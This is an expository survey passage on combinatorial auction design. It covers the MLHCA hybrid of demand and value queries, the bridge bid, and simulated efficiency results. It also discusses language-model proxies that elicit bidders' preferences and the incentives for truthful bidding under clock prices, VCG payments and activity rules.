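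The proof uses a larger version, with ten identical licenses. One bidder would pay $100 for one license and nothing extra for more. The other values x licenses at 9x + x²/25 dollars, so nine are worth $84.24 and ten are worth $94. Welfare is highest, at $184.24, when the first bidder gets one license and the second gets nine. But the second bidder names all ten licenses at prices below $9.40 per license and none at higher prices. The best allocation of named bundles is therefore worth $100, or 54 percent of the maximum. With more licenses, this share can fall arbitrarily close to 50 percent.

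### Why this doesn't contradict the earlier theorem

Blumrosen and Nisan's method for recovering every value from demand queries requires a separate price for each good, but in Soumalias and colleagues' proof, all ten licenses share one price.

Separate prices remove this difficulty. The auctioneer can price one of the two licenses at $20, more than Ana would pay, and vary the price of the other. Ana buys the other license whenever it costs less than $4, which reveals her value for one. She also names a single license, so the auctioneer has a bid that is compatible with Ben's. This amounts to charging more for a second license than for the first.

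The loss of welfare depends on both the shared price and how the auctioneer chooses the allocation. Because the price is shared, the auctioneer can't learn Ana's value for one license, since her answers would be the same for any value between $0 and $5. But Ben values a license at $9, so splitting the licenses always achieves at least 90 percent of the benchmark, wherever Ana's value falls in that range. In the market with ten licenses, the winning bid leaves nine unsold, and giving those to the second bidder would reach the full benchmark without another query. The auctioneer does neither because winner determination treats bundles that bidders haven't named as worthless.

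The theorem is directly relevant only to the simulated spectrum markets with identical licenses, SRVM and MRVM (two or three copies of each of 42 kinds). Auctions that use only demand queries still fall short in GSVM and LSVM, where every license is unique. Unless the prices clear the market, the bundles that bidders name in a round usually overlap or leave licenses unsold. The bundles in a value round, as in MLCA, always fit together.

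### How an extra answer can lower efficiency

In MLHCA, as in the combinatorial clock auction (CCA), a named bundle counts as a bid at its inferred value (the highest price at which the bidder named it) until a value query reveals the true value. Inferred values can be far too low, and by different amounts for different bundles. The auctioneer may then reject a good allocation for a worse one whose bids are closer to the true values.

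Soumalias and colleagues give an example in which one demand query eliminates nearly all of the welfare. Suppose Ana would pay $400 for a camera, $2 for a strap, and $400 for both. Ben would pay $1.10 for the camera and nothing for the strap.

| Query | Camera | Strap | Ana names | Ben names | Winning bids so far | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | camera | camera | tie for the camera at $1.00 | depends on the tie |
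| 2 | $1.20 | $1.00 | camera | nothing | Ana: camera, $1.20 | $400 |
| 3 | $401 | $1.00 | strap | nothing | Ana: strap, $1.00; Ben: camera, $1.00 | $3.10 |

After the second query, the auctioneer would give Ana the camera, which is the best allocation. The third query adds Ana's bid of $1 for the strap. That bid and Ben's earlier bid of $1 for the camera total $2, which beats Ana's bid of $1.20 for the camera. The auctioneer would now give Ben the camera and Ana the strap, although Ana values the camera at $400. Efficiency falls from 100 percent to less than 1 percent.

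The jump to $401 is extreme, but milder efficiency drops occur in ordinary simulations. In LSVM, the CCA's average efficiency was higher after five demand queries than after 100. An auction with only value queries can't lose efficiency this way if bidders are truthful, because its totals always equal the true welfare. Bidders in the CCA can also prevent these drops by raising their bid on every bundle they named to their true value for it.

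### The bridge bid

An auctioneer who switches from demand queries to value queries risks a similar drop. Suppose the third question in the example is a value query instead. Ana says the strap is worth $2 to her, and Ben says the camera is worth $1.10 to him. These values total $3.10, which is more than Ana's inferred value of $1.20 for the camera, so the auctioneer again gives the camera to Ben.

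MLHCA avoids this with its first value query, which Soumalias and colleagues call the bridge bid. After the last demand query, the auctioneer works out which bundle each bidder would win if the auction ended there, then asks each bidder for its value for that bundle. Ana reports $400 for the camera, so an allocation with a total of $3.10 can't replace the one that gives her the camera.

From then on, efficiency cannot fall below its level at the switch. The bridge bid records the true welfare of the current allocation. Another allocation can replace this one only if its bids add up to more, and an allocation's bids never add up to more than its true welfare. The new allocation's true welfare must therefore be at least as high.

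In MRVM, skipping the bridge bid made average efficiency fall by 7.3 percentage points at the switch from demand to value queries, and the auction took 20 value queries to recover. The first value round raised total bids by more than 70 percent while lowering true welfare by more than 7 percent. The effect was smaller in the other domains because competition is weaker in MRVM, which keeps prices in the demand rounds far below what the bundles are worth. With enough value queries, the auction reached about the same efficiency with or without the bridge bid, but an auctioneer who can't observe efficiency can't tell whether it has recovered.

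Hwang tested the same device in simulated share trading. With few value queries, it raised efficiency by 5.6 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on how much credit the platform gave to demand answers.

### Forty demand queries and sixty value queries

MLHCA combines parts of earlier designs:

1. Send 20 demand queries, raising prices by the CCA's rule but in larger steps.
2. Train a model of each bidder and send 20 more demand queries, choosing prices as in ML-CCA. If a set of prices clears the market, stop.
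3. Ask each bidder for its bridge bid.
4. Train the models on all the answers so far and use them to choose 59 more value queries, as in MLCA.
5. Choose the allocation with the highest total of bids, using true values where bidders reported them and inferred values elsewhere.

In each training pass, the model first learns from the demand answers and then from the value answers.

Soumalias and colleagues compared MLHCA with three rivals on 50 simulated markets per domain. Each auction used 100 queries per bidder, all value queries in BOCA and all demand queries in ML-CCA and the CCA. The last two columns show the results when bidders also report their true values for every bundle they named and for the 100 bundles most profitable at the final prices, which raises the total to between 201 and 300 queries per bidder.

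| Domain | MLHCA | BOCA | ML-CCA | CCA | ML-CCA, extra bids | CCA, extra bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 0.00% | not reported | 1.77% | 9.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LSVM | 0.04% | 0.39% | 8.36% | 17.44% | 0.05% | 0.24% |
| SRVM | 0.00% | 0.06% | 0.41% | 0.37% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MRVM | 4.81% | 7.77% | 6.94% | 7.53% | 6.32% | 6.82% |

*Average efficiency loss*

Among the 100-query auctions, MLHCA had the lowest loss in every domain. It beat BOCA's final result after 58 queries in LSVM and 54 in MRVM. It beat ML-CCA's final result after 42 queries in three domains and after 74 in MRVM. The 42nd query was the first value query chosen by the model, immediately after the bridge bid.

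The large gaps between MLHCA and the CCA in GSVM and LSVM are weak evidence about the order of queries, because the CCA in that comparison has no supplementary round. With the supplementary bids, the CCA's loss falls to 0.24 percent in LSVM and to zero in GSVM, assuming that bidders choose and value up to 200 bundles well. MLHCA needs fewer values and does not require bidders to choose the bundles.

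In MRVM, MLHCA's efficiency is at least 1.5 percentage points higher than that of every other design, even when the others use two or three times as many queries. This comparison matters most because MRVM is the only domain that earlier designs had not nearly solved. The last 50 demand queries in ML-CCA raised efficiency by only 0.3 points, while the last 30 value queries in MLHCA raised it by more than 1.8 points. Canada's 2014 auction, which MRVM imitates, raised $5.27 billion, so Soumalias and colleagues estimate that a gain of two points would be worth over $100 million. That estimate assumes the simulated gain would carry over to real companies.

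The seller doesn't always benefit. The revenue comparison uses VCG payments, which charge each winner the welfare the other bidders lose because it takes part. In MRVM, MLHCA's revenue was 28 percent of the benchmark welfare, compared with 42 percent for BOCA. Bids from demand rounds are too low in this domain to raise what the winners pay, and MLHCA has only 60 value queries, compared with 100 for BOCA. In LSVM and SRVM, MLHCA's revenue was slightly higher than BOCA's.

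The simulated bidders always named their best bundle and reported exact values. Soumalias and colleagues tuned the models separately for each type of bidder in each domain, such as local, regional and national bidders in MRVM, by testing them on other simulated bidders of the same type. A regulator never sees real companies' valuations, so it would have to tune the models on a simulator that might misrepresent those companies. The computation for one MRVM market took about a week on a single machine, or roughly 100 minutes per round. Holding five rounds a day, as Canada did, would be difficult at that speed.

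### What the models learn from each type of answer

To find out why the combination works, Soumalias and colleagues trained models on 60 answers from a simulated bidder. The answers were either all to demand queries, all to random value queries, or 40 to demand queries and 20 to random value queries. They then tested the models on random bundles and on bundles that the bidder would buy at random prices. The second test matters more for an auction, because good allocations consist mostly of bundles that bidders want. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the average bundle value, for national bidders in MRVM and for bidders in LSVM.

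| Training answers | MRVM, random bundles | MRVM, bundles bought | LSVM, random bundles | LSVM, bundles bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 demand, 20 value | 3.7% | 4.4% | 46% | 33% |
| 60 demand | 10.3% | 12.8% | 110% | 11% |
| 60 value | 5.2% | 23.6% | 30% | 46% |

In MRVM, the mixture was best on both tests. Models trained on random value queries did poorly on the bundles the bidder would buy, underestimating their value, because hardly any bundles in the training data resembled them. Models trained on demand answers ranked the bundles well but misjudged their overall level of value. The 20 value answers in the mixture largely corrected this error.

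This pattern does not hold in the other domains. In LSVM, demand answers alone gave the lowest error on bundles the bidder would buy, and value answers alone gave the lowest error on random bundles. In GSVM and SRVM, where valuations are easier to learn, models trained only on value answers had a lower average error on both tests than models trained on the mixture. MLHCA still had the lowest loss of the 100-query auctions in all four domains, so better learning from mixed answers can't be the whole explanation. Its later questions probably also help, because they are about bundles that can all be allocated together and focus on those predicted to be promising, whereas the value answers in this experiment were for random bundles.

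### Reversing the order

Soumalias and colleagues also tested an auction that puts the value queries first. It starts with 20 random value queries, uses the models to choose 60 more, and ends with 20 demand queries.

| Domain | MLHCA | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 0.00% | 0.28% |
| LSVM | 0.04% | 5.12% |
| SRVM | 0.00% | 0.08% |

*Average efficiency loss*

The final demand queries brought no improvement in any of these domains, even in LSVM, where there was still much to gain. By then the models could predict demand fairly well, but the bundles bidders named didn't fit together. In SRVM the reversed auction found the best allocation in 49 of the 50 markets, and the difference from MLHCA could be due to chance. The paper reports no result for MRVM.

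The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of asking in the wrong order. In LSVM, the reversed auction had already fallen more than five percentage points short before its first demand query. BOCA, which uses only value queries, lost 0.39 percent in the same domain, and an older value-query auction without BOCA's optimistic estimates lost 0.70 percent, so value queries can do much better than they did in the reversed auction. One possible cause is that the researchers used the same model settings for both orders, after tuning them on a mixture of 40 demand answers and 30 value answers, which is much closer to the data MLHCA collects than to the data the reversed auction collects. BOCA is a stronger baseline, and MLHCA's advantage over it in LSVM is about a third of a percentage point.

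### When to switch

MLHCA always switches to value queries after 40 demand queries. Soumalias and colleagues suggest that a future version could decide during the auction when to switch, and use BOCA's method of exploring bundles whose predicted values are uncertain.

Hwang's simulations suggest that exactly when the auction switches from demand to value queries may not matter much, as long as both types get a reasonable share. With 18 queries in total, switching after eight or sixteen demand queries instead of twelve lowered efficiency by less than two percentage points. The total number of queries mattered more. When it rose from 8 to 48, the efficiency of the combined method rose from 67.6 to 95.3 percent, while that of value queries alone rose only from 42.2 to 49.9 percent.

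Hwang's tests support the order of queries in a different kind of market, but don't include MLHCA. Paul Tosta and colleagues cite MLHCA in their October 2026 paper but mainly compare their method with Bayesian pricing. Neither paper tests whether MLHCA's advantage in MRVM would persist if bidders made mistakes in their answers or the models were tuned on the wrong kind of bidder.

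## Can a language model answer part of the questions for the bidder?

In the auctions described so far, the bidder personally answers every question. A proxy is software that could take over some of this work by learning about the bidder's preferences and answering most of the auctioneer's questions. The learning algorithms of Lahaie and Parkes can serve as proxies, but they have no background knowledge about the goods. A language model has such knowledge, so it can infer that a bidder who wants a tablet may also want a stylus. It can also use answers written in ordinary sentences.

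### From one answer to a full list of bids

In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) use language models as the bidders' proxies in Lahaie and Parkes's auction. Each proxy sends the auctioneer a list of bundles and their values, which also serve as that bidder's prices. As before, a bidder who prefers a bundle other than the one proposed reveals an error in the list.

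The classical proxy builds its list with Lahaie and Parkes's learning algorithm. Huang and colleagues change this step by step:

- In the first design, the language model decides what to do next. It can ask for the value of a bundle, ask which bundle the bidder would buy, or declare the bidder satisfied.
- The second design also estimates a value for every bundle the bidder hasn't valued yet. The proxy bids 75 percent of each estimate, to avoid offering more than the bidder would pay.
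- The third design begins with one open question, such as which electronics the bidder wants and how much it would pay for them at most.
- The hybrid design works like the third for the first ten proposals, then switches to the classical algorithm. It multiplies the old estimates by 0.95 at each further proposal, so they fall to about half after 14 proposals and a tenth after 45.

The caution about high estimates seems justified. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that language models tend to overestimate what people will pay, though less so when given a person's past choices of cheaper options.

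In the camera market, estimates can speed up the search. Suppose each proxy asks one open question and then estimates every value correctly, except that Ben's proxy puts the tripod at $5 instead of $6. With bids set at 75 percent of the estimates, Ana bids $7.50 for the body and lens and Ben bids $3.75 for the tripod, for a total of $11.25. No other allocation totals more than $9, so the auctioneer has found the best one after one question to each bidder.

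The discount can also mislead the auctioneer. If Ana's proxy asks what all three goods are worth to her, her exact answer of $12 exceeds the best allocation's discounted total of $11.25, so the auctioneer proposes giving her everything. (The bridge bid in MLHCA guards against a similar problem.) A demand query corrects the mistake. All three goods cost Ana $12 and leave her no surplus, while the body and lens cost $7.50 and leave her $2.50, so she chooses the pair. Once she confirms that the pair is worth $10, the best allocation totals $13.75 and the auctioneer selects it again.

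If the language model declares Ana satisfied without asking her, the mistake remains. The bidders' own acceptance of the final proposal proves that the allocation is efficient, and a model's guess cannot replace it. The hybrid restores this guarantee by returning to the classical algorithm. Many people may want the final say anyway. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about everyday uses of AI. Participants often wanted an AI agent to do much of the work while they kept some involvement or the final authority.

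### Ten questions or two

Huang and colleagues tested their proxies in nine simulated auctions, each with six goods and three bidders. The goods in each auction were electronics, preserves such as jam, or scooters and bicycles. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played both the proxies and the bidders. For each bidder, it first wrote a description with dollar values for some bundles and rules for valuing others. It then worked out a value for each of the 63 non-empty bundles. These values determined both the full-information benchmark and the bidder's answers to formal queries.

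| Proxy | Questions per bidder to reach 75% efficiency |
|---|---|
| classical algorithm | about 10 |
| language model chooses the questions | about 10 |
| language model also estimates values | 4 |
| one open question added | 2 |

The claim that using a language model cuts the number of questions fivefold comes from the last row. Letting the model choose the questions made almost no difference, so the savings came from the estimates and the open-ended question.

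An efficiency of 75 percent is a modest target, which the auctioneer in the camera market could reach by giving everything to Ana. The advantage also disappears when the goal is to know a valuation exactly. In a separate test with one bidder at a time, the hybrid had the smaller average error over the first 50 questions, but the classical algorithm reached zero error about ten questions sooner. Huang and colleagues explain that the language model wastes some queries and that open questions help more with approximate values than with exact ones.

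The benchmark depends on the language model's reasoning. One simulated bidder, a digital artist, would pay $120 for Apple's best stylus and $720 for that stylus with an iPad Air. To value the iPad Air with an older stylus, the model starts with $600 for the iPad, adds an estimated $80 for the stylus, and deducts 10 percent from the total because the stylus is not the best one. The result is $612, so the older stylus adds only $12 to the iPad's value, despite the $80 estimate. The benchmark treats values produced this way as the bidder's true preferences. A proxy that runs on the same model may well predict them by similar reasoning, but a real artist might think differently.

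As a check, Huang and colleagues ran the same descriptions through other language models, including Google's gemini-1.5-flash, and got broadly similar values. This suggests the descriptions are clear, but real bidders may not describe their preferences as clearly.

The method would also be hard to use in larger markets, because the model estimates each bundle separately. With twenty goods, that would take over a million estimates per bidder.

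### One description and 300 comparisons

A design for university courses avoids this problem by using the language model's answers to train a second model. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, study markets without money, in which students want combinations of courses that have limited seats. Some business schools already use a system called Course Match, where students enter a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses. Laboratory experiments found that students make little use of the adjustments and sometimes make mistakes. In an earlier design, students also compared pairs of schedules. In the new one, each student writes a single description, and a language model makes the comparisons:

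1. Train neural networks on the values the student entered.
2. Choose two schedules and ask the language model which one the student would prefer, given the description.
3. Adjust the networks to fit the answer, and return to step 2 until there are about 300 answers.
4. Use the trained networks as the student's valuation when assigning courses.

The system keeps ten networks that start from different random settings. To choose a comparison, it draws networks at random and pairs the schedules that each rates highest. The comparisons therefore concentrate on schedules that some of the networks, but not all, rate highly.

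In simulations, students' final schedules were worth 19.3 percent more than those based only on the values they had entered, and 74 percent of students were better off. When students answered twenty comparisons themselves, as in the earlier design, the value rose by 14.2 percent.

The language model chose the right schedule in only about 72 percent of comparisons, so the design needs ways to limit the damage from errors. One is a template that makes the model list the courses in each schedule, then check for favorites, complements and substitutes before it chooses. Without the template, accuracy fell to 60 percent and the gain fell to 3.3 percent, an amount that could be due to chance.

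The other safeguard limits how much a single answer can change the networks. If a network assigns probability p to the language model's answer, the usual training penalty is −ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The replacement is (1 − p^0.3)/0.3, which never exceeds 3.33. At p = 0.0001, the usual penalty is 9.2 and the replacement is 3.1. With the usual penalty, the gain was only 8.3 percent.

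Soumalias and colleagues prove that if the language model is right more than half of the time, the student's true valuation still minimizes the training penalty. In practice, being right slightly more than half of the time is not enough. They replaced the language model with simulated answers that contained random errors:

| Share of correct answers | Change in schedule value |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
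| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

The real language model was right slightly more often than the simulated one in the first row, but its gain was smaller. A likely reason is that its errors were systematic. For example, it had trouble with numerical trade-offs, and repeating the same error in many comparisons can mislead the networks more than scattered errors do.

The 19.3 percent gain doesn't show how well the system would divide scarce seats, because the simulation gave every course unlimited capacity. The gain depends on how accurately students report their values at the start. When the simulated students made about half as many mistakes, the gain was 3.9 percent, small enough that it could be due to chance.

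### How much is a sentence worth?

Huang and colleagues count an open question and a value query as one question each, although the answer to an open question may contain much more information. One simulated bidder in the market for preserves wants the raspberry spread and the strawberry jam, and would pay $10 for either jar or $17 for both. This sentence answers three value queries. If the bidder has no use for the other four products, the sentence also determines the values of all 63 bundles.

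The comparison changes a lot when measured in bits. The digital artist's answer to the open question is 187 characters long, or about 1,500 bits at eight bits per character. Reporting all 63 values in whole dollars up to $2,047 would take 693 bits. But the number of bits is a poor measure of how hard it is for a person to answer. Most people could say the sentence in a few seconds, while working out 63 values could take an hour. Neither study measured how much effort real people needed.

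Nisan and Segal's lower bound on communication also applies to natural language, so a language model proxy can help only if the bidder's preferences follow a pattern that the bidder can describe or the model can guess.

### What people write

Experiments suggest that descriptions written by real people contain less information than simulated ones. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 new choices, which the researchers compared with predictions by the language model Claude Opus 4.5.

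| What the model knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| nothing | 65% |
| the person's written instructions | 71% |
| instructions that the model wrote after seeing the 13 choices | 73% |
| the 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Two past choices were enough to match the participants' written instructions, as long as the choices were not from the easy pairs. In the simulated auctions, by contrast, one open question was about as useful as three formal ones, each of which can reveal more than a choice between two options. The participants struggled mostly with writing the instructions, since instructions the model wrote worked about as well as the choices. The model's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

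The participants also couldn't tell which method suited them. They were given a choice between an agent that used their instructions and one that used their past choices. Excluding those for whom the two agents were equally accurate, 56 percent picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

Attitudes to risk may be harder to describe than a wish for a certain jam, and the experiment did not involve bundles. But short descriptions were also a problem in the course simulations. The standard prompt told the simulated students to mention every group of complements and substitutes and leave nothing out. When the descriptions were limited to about 180 words, the gain fell from 19.3 to 10.4 percent. At about 80 words it was 6.5 percent, a gain that could be due to chance. The participants in the lottery experiment wrote about 45 words on average.

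Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) report more encouraging results from a larger experiment in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*. They asked 781 online workers to describe the tasks they like and then rank 50 tasks. Most participants sorted their favorites and left much of the list in its original random order. Fully sorting 50 tasks takes about 39 moves on average, but the submitted rankings were only about 19 moves from the starting order.

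A language model used each description to estimate how much the person would value each task. Two days later, 704 participants returned and chose among up to three tasks that different assignment methods had selected for them. When many people wanted the same tasks, both the description method and a method based on participants' own rankings tended to select tasks that participants preferred to the one they got by applying for a single task. The descriptions therefore contained useful information, but the experiment doesn't show that they worked better than rankings. The description method also used each person's top-ranked task, and it assigned tasks by a different rule. Each person received only one task, so complements played no role.

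Descriptions also help when the list of options is long or changes. One worker ruled out any task that needs a microphone or webcam, and that rule also covers tasks that aren't on the list yet. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a newer experiment by the same researchers with 10 to 100 options. The effort people put into ranking leveled off as the list grew, while the language model could evaluate extra options with almost no extra work. In the essay's simulated market, where customers look for contractors, most of the gain came from having a language model read the customers' free text, and follow-up questions added little.

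Language models can also predict something about people's preferences before asking them any questions. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But an auctioneer needs to know how bidders differ. If Ana's and Ben's proxies both answered as a typical photographer would, the auctioneer could not tell whether Ana or Ben should get the lens.

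Proxies could also favor bidders who write well. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated as buyers and sellers. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person, and depended systematically on who wrote the instructions.

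## Do bidders have reason to answer truthfully?

Most of the query counts so far assume that bidders answer honestly. The guarantees depend on this assumption, but the lower bounds don't, because they hold even for bidders who cooperate. If bidders misreport their preferences, the best allocation for the reported preferences can be far from the best one for the real preferences. Posted prices avoid this problem by asking each bidder only once, but an auction that queries the same bidder again gives that bidder a chance to influence what it will pay.

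### Asking for less to pay less

Suppose an auctioneer sells two identical licenses at a common price that starts at $1 and rises in steps of $1. Ana values one license at $10 and both at $18. Ben values one at $6.50 and has no use for a second.

If both answer honestly, Ana asks for two licenses and Ben for one until the price reaches $7, when Ben drops out. Ana pays $14 and keeps a surplus of $4. If she asks for only one license from the start, demand equals supply at once. She then pays $1 and keeps a surplus of $9, but welfare falls from $18 to $16.50. These valuations satisfy the gross substitutes condition, so a bidder can gain by answering untruthfully even where the best allocation is easy to find.

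Economists call this demand reduction. *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction* (2022) finds that answering the clock truthfully is never an equilibrium in its model. When each extra unit is worth less than the one before, bidders gain by reducing demand, as Ana does. When each extra unit is worth at least as much as the one before, the weaker bidder gains by asking only for the units the stronger one leaves, which ends the auction early.

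### Paying for the loss to others

VCG payments remove Ana's reason to hide her demand. Each winner pays the welfare that the other bidders lose because it takes part:

payment of bidder i = (best welfare of the others without i) − (welfare of the others in the chosen allocation).

| Payment rule | Ana's answers | She gets | She pays | Her surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clock price | honest | both | $14.00 | $4.00 |
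| clock price | asks for one | one | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| VCG | honest | both | $6.50 | $11.50 |
| VCG | denies wanting a second | one | $0 | $10.00 |

A bidder's surplus under this rule is its own value plus the others' welfare, minus the welfare the others could achieve if it were absent. The bidder cannot change the amount subtracted, so it wants the auctioneer to maximize total welfare. An auctioneer who finds the exact optimum will do that if the bidder answers honestly.

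When the auctioneer asks questions in several rounds, VCG payments make honesty an ex post equilibrium. Each bidder does best by answering honestly whatever the others' valuations are, provided the others answer honestly too. To calculate these payments, the auctioneer must find the exact optimal allocation with all the bidders, and again with each winner removed.

Meeting the second requirement can take extra queries. In the first camera example, four queries proved that Ana should get the body and lens and Ben the tripod, but they showed only that Ben's value for all three goods was between $6 and $15. Ana's payment is that value minus $6, so it could have been anywhere from $0 to $9. Two more value queries, one to each bidder about all three goods, showed that Ana pays $4 and Ben pays $2.

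With n bidders, the auctioneer must solve n + 1 allocation problems. Hudson and Sandholm note that even if each answer helped with at most one of them, the number of queries would grow only n-fold.

### When the allocation is only nearly the best

The argument fails if the auctioneer settles for an approximation. Nisan gives an example in lecture slides with three identical units and two bidders, here Ana and Ben:

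| Units | Ana's value | Ben's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.90 | $2.00 |
| 2 | $2.00 | $2.90 |
| 3 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

The best allocation gives Ana one unit and Ben two, worth $4.80 in total. An algorithm that first rounds every value down to whole dollars gives Ana two units and Ben one, worth $4. Without Ana, Ben would have all three units, worth $3, so she pays $3 − $2 = $1 and has a surplus of $1. If she claims that one unit is worth $5 to her and leaves her other answers unchanged, the algorithm switches to the best allocation. She then pays $3 − $2.90 = $0.10 and has a surplus of $1.80. Her surplus rises by 80 cents, which is the difference in total value between the two allocations.

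*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) proves that, with VCG payments, no reasonable algorithm makes honesty a dominant strategy unless it always finds an optimal allocation. An algorithm is reasonable in this sense if, whenever only one bidder wants a good, that bidder gets it.

Ana's lie raises welfare, and the only reason to lie in such auctions is to help the algorithm. But a real bidder would have to guess what the others will report and how the algorithm will respond, and a wrong guess can make the allocation worse. Nisan and Ronen therefore propose a "second chance". Along with an honest report, each bidder may submit an appeal suggesting a different input for the algorithm. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the suggested inputs and compares the results using the original reports. A bidder who thinks a lie would help can test it in an appeal while still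 reporting honestly.

The algorithm's error also limits how much a bidder can gain by lying. If the bidder cannot influence what the others could achieve without it, the gain is at most the welfare the algorithm leaves unrealized. In *Average-case analysis of VCG with approximate resource allocation algorithms*, Vorobeychik and Engel use an algorithm's average performance, which may be much better than its worst case, to bound the incentive to misreport. But even an error of 1 percent of total welfare can be a large share of one bidder's surplus.

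An auctioneer can keep full truthfulness by restricting the possible allocations in advance and finding the exact best one among them. Qiu and Weinberg do this in their auctions that allocate goods in blocks. Computing the allocation and payments takes n + 1 runs of the same procedure, and the welfare loss comes from the excluded allocations.

### Rules for consistent answers

Spectrum auctions rely on activity rules, which reject answers that don't fit a bidder's earlier ones. *On the Economic Efficiency of the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2015) describes the basic rule. Suppose a bidder names bundle S at time s and bundle T at a later time t. The second choice makes sense only if the price of S has risen by at least as much as the price of T:

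p_t(S) − p_s(S) ≥ p_t(T) − p_s(T).

For example, suppose Ben conceals his interest in the camera body by naming only the tripod when the body costs $2.40 and the tripod $1.60. Later, when the body costs $3.60 and the tripod $2.40, he asks for both. The rule forbids this bid because the pair's price has risen by $2 and the tripod's by only $0.80. A truthful bidder who declined to add the body at $2.40 would not add it at $3.60.

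The same paper considers truthful bidding a reasonable assumption under such rules, because in their general form the rules allow only answers that fit some valuation. But that valuation need not be the bidder's own. When Ana asks for one license instead of two, she behaves exactly like someone who wants only one, so no consistency check can expose her. Similarly, the MLHCA paper by Soumalias and colleagues proves that the training error of a bidder's model stays above zero if no valuation fits the answers, but notes that this cannot detect other lies.

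Older activity rules gave each license a number of points and stopped bidders from moving to bundles with more points as prices rose. Ausubel and Baranov found that these rules, and some hybrids with the price test, could interfere with honest bidding. In 2019 they showed that a clock rule based entirely on whether a bidder's choices are consistent can bring bidders' surpluses close to those under VCG payments. Soumalias and colleagues point out that this rule works even if prices sometimes fall, so ML-CCA can use it.

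Another rule limits the supplementary bids. If a bidder named the body and lens in the last clock round, when the tripod cost $2.40, its bid for all three goods may exceed its bid for the pair by at most $2.40. Without this rule, a bidder could use losing bids to raise another's payment. Under VCG payments, Ben pays Ana's bid for all three goods minus her bid for the pair, or $12 − $10 = $2 if she is honest. If she could bid $15.90 for all three, Ben would pay $5.90, while the allocation and her own payment would stay the same. The rule prevents her from raising his payment above $2.40.

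### Payments that the losers can't beat

VCG payments can also bring in very little money. Suppose Ana would pay $10 for the body and lens together but nothing for either alone, Ben would pay $8 for the body, and Cara would pay $8 for the lens. Ben and Cara win and pay $2 each, although Ana offered $10 for the same goods.

Many combinatorial clock auctions (CCAs) therefore use VCG-nearest payments. The payments must be high enough that no group of bidders would offer the seller more for a different allocation. Of the payments that meet this condition, the auctioneer considers those with the lowest total and chooses the ones closest to the VCG payments. Here the lowest total is $10, so Ben and Cara pay $5 each.

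This brings back some reason to lie. If Ben claims the body is worth only $6 to him, he and Cara still win. His VCG payment stays at $2, but hers rises to $4, and the payments closest to these that add up to $10 are now $4 for him and $6 for her. Ben saves $1. Soumalias and colleagues cite Peter Cramton's argument that the rule nonetheless gives good incentives in practice. Lying is risky for Ben because he doesn't know how much he can understate his value before he loses.

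### What the learning auctions prove

A learning auction gives bidders another way to influence the outcome, because an answer affects which questions come next. Brero and colleagues show how a bidder can gain from this by lying in MLCA, their value-query auction. Suppose Ana values the body at $2, the lens at $1.10 and both at $2, while Ben values each at $1 and both at $2. Each bidder answers two queries, and the model predicts a bundle's value by adding the values of its goods.

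The first queries ask Ana about the lens and Ben about both goods. If Ana honestly answers $1.10, the auctioneer next asks her about both goods and never learns that she wants the body. She gets the lens for $1, a surplus of $0.10. If she says the lens is worth only $0.90, the model predicts that Ben should have both goods, and the auctioneer, searching for a new question, asks her about the body. She gets it for $1, a surplus of $1. Total welfare also rises, from $2.10 to $3.

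MLCA makes this lie unnecessary by letting bidders volunteer a limited number of values at the start. Ana could report that the body is worth $2 to her. The auction also hides each bidder's queries from the others, and when it chooses queries with one bidder left out, it doesn't use that bidder's answers.

Brero and colleagues prove that honesty is an ex post equilibrium under two assumptions:

- If the other bidders are honest, a bidder's answers don't affect the welfare that the auction finds for the others without that bidder.
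- If everyone is honest, the auction finds the best allocation.

The first assumption is only approximately true, because Ana's answers affect which questions Ben gets, and his answers can later count toward her payment. In simulations, Brero and colleagues tried several manipulations and found none that raised a bidder's surplus. Their auction is still vulnerable to collusion and to bidders who want to hurt a rival.

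The same proof applies to MLHCA's value queries, but not to its earlier demand queries, which rely on activity rules. MLHCA found the best allocation in all 50 simulated markets in GSVM and SRVM, and in 49 of 50 in LSVM. In MRVM it lost almost 5 percent of the welfare on average, so the second assumption fails there.

### How much welfare does truthfulness cost?

An auctioneer who needs exact truthfulness may have to accept a worse guarantee. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) proves this for three bidders who are each subadditive or single-minded. If incentives are ignored, polynomial communication is enough to guarantee half of the benchmark. A deterministic truthful auction needs exponential communication to guarantee more than (√3 − 1)/2, or about 36.6 percent. The only earlier result of this kind was for two XOS bidders, where the corresponding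 shares were 75 percent and about 74.6 percent.

The intuition comes from the price that the single-minded bidder faces. In a truthful auction, this price can depend on the others' answers but not on the bidder's own. Suppose the two subadditive bidders could reach a welfare of $100 together, and the price of the single-minded bidder's bundle is $36.60. Two things can go wrong:

- The single-minded bidder values the bundle at slightly more than $36.60 and buys it, but the remaining goods turn out to be worth almost nothing to the others. Welfare is about $36.60 out of $100.
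- The bidder values the bundle at slightly less and doesn't buy, but the others could have reached $100 without those goods. The benchmark is about $136.60. Polynomial communication may secure only half of the subadditive bidders' $100, so welfare is $50, again 36.6 percent.

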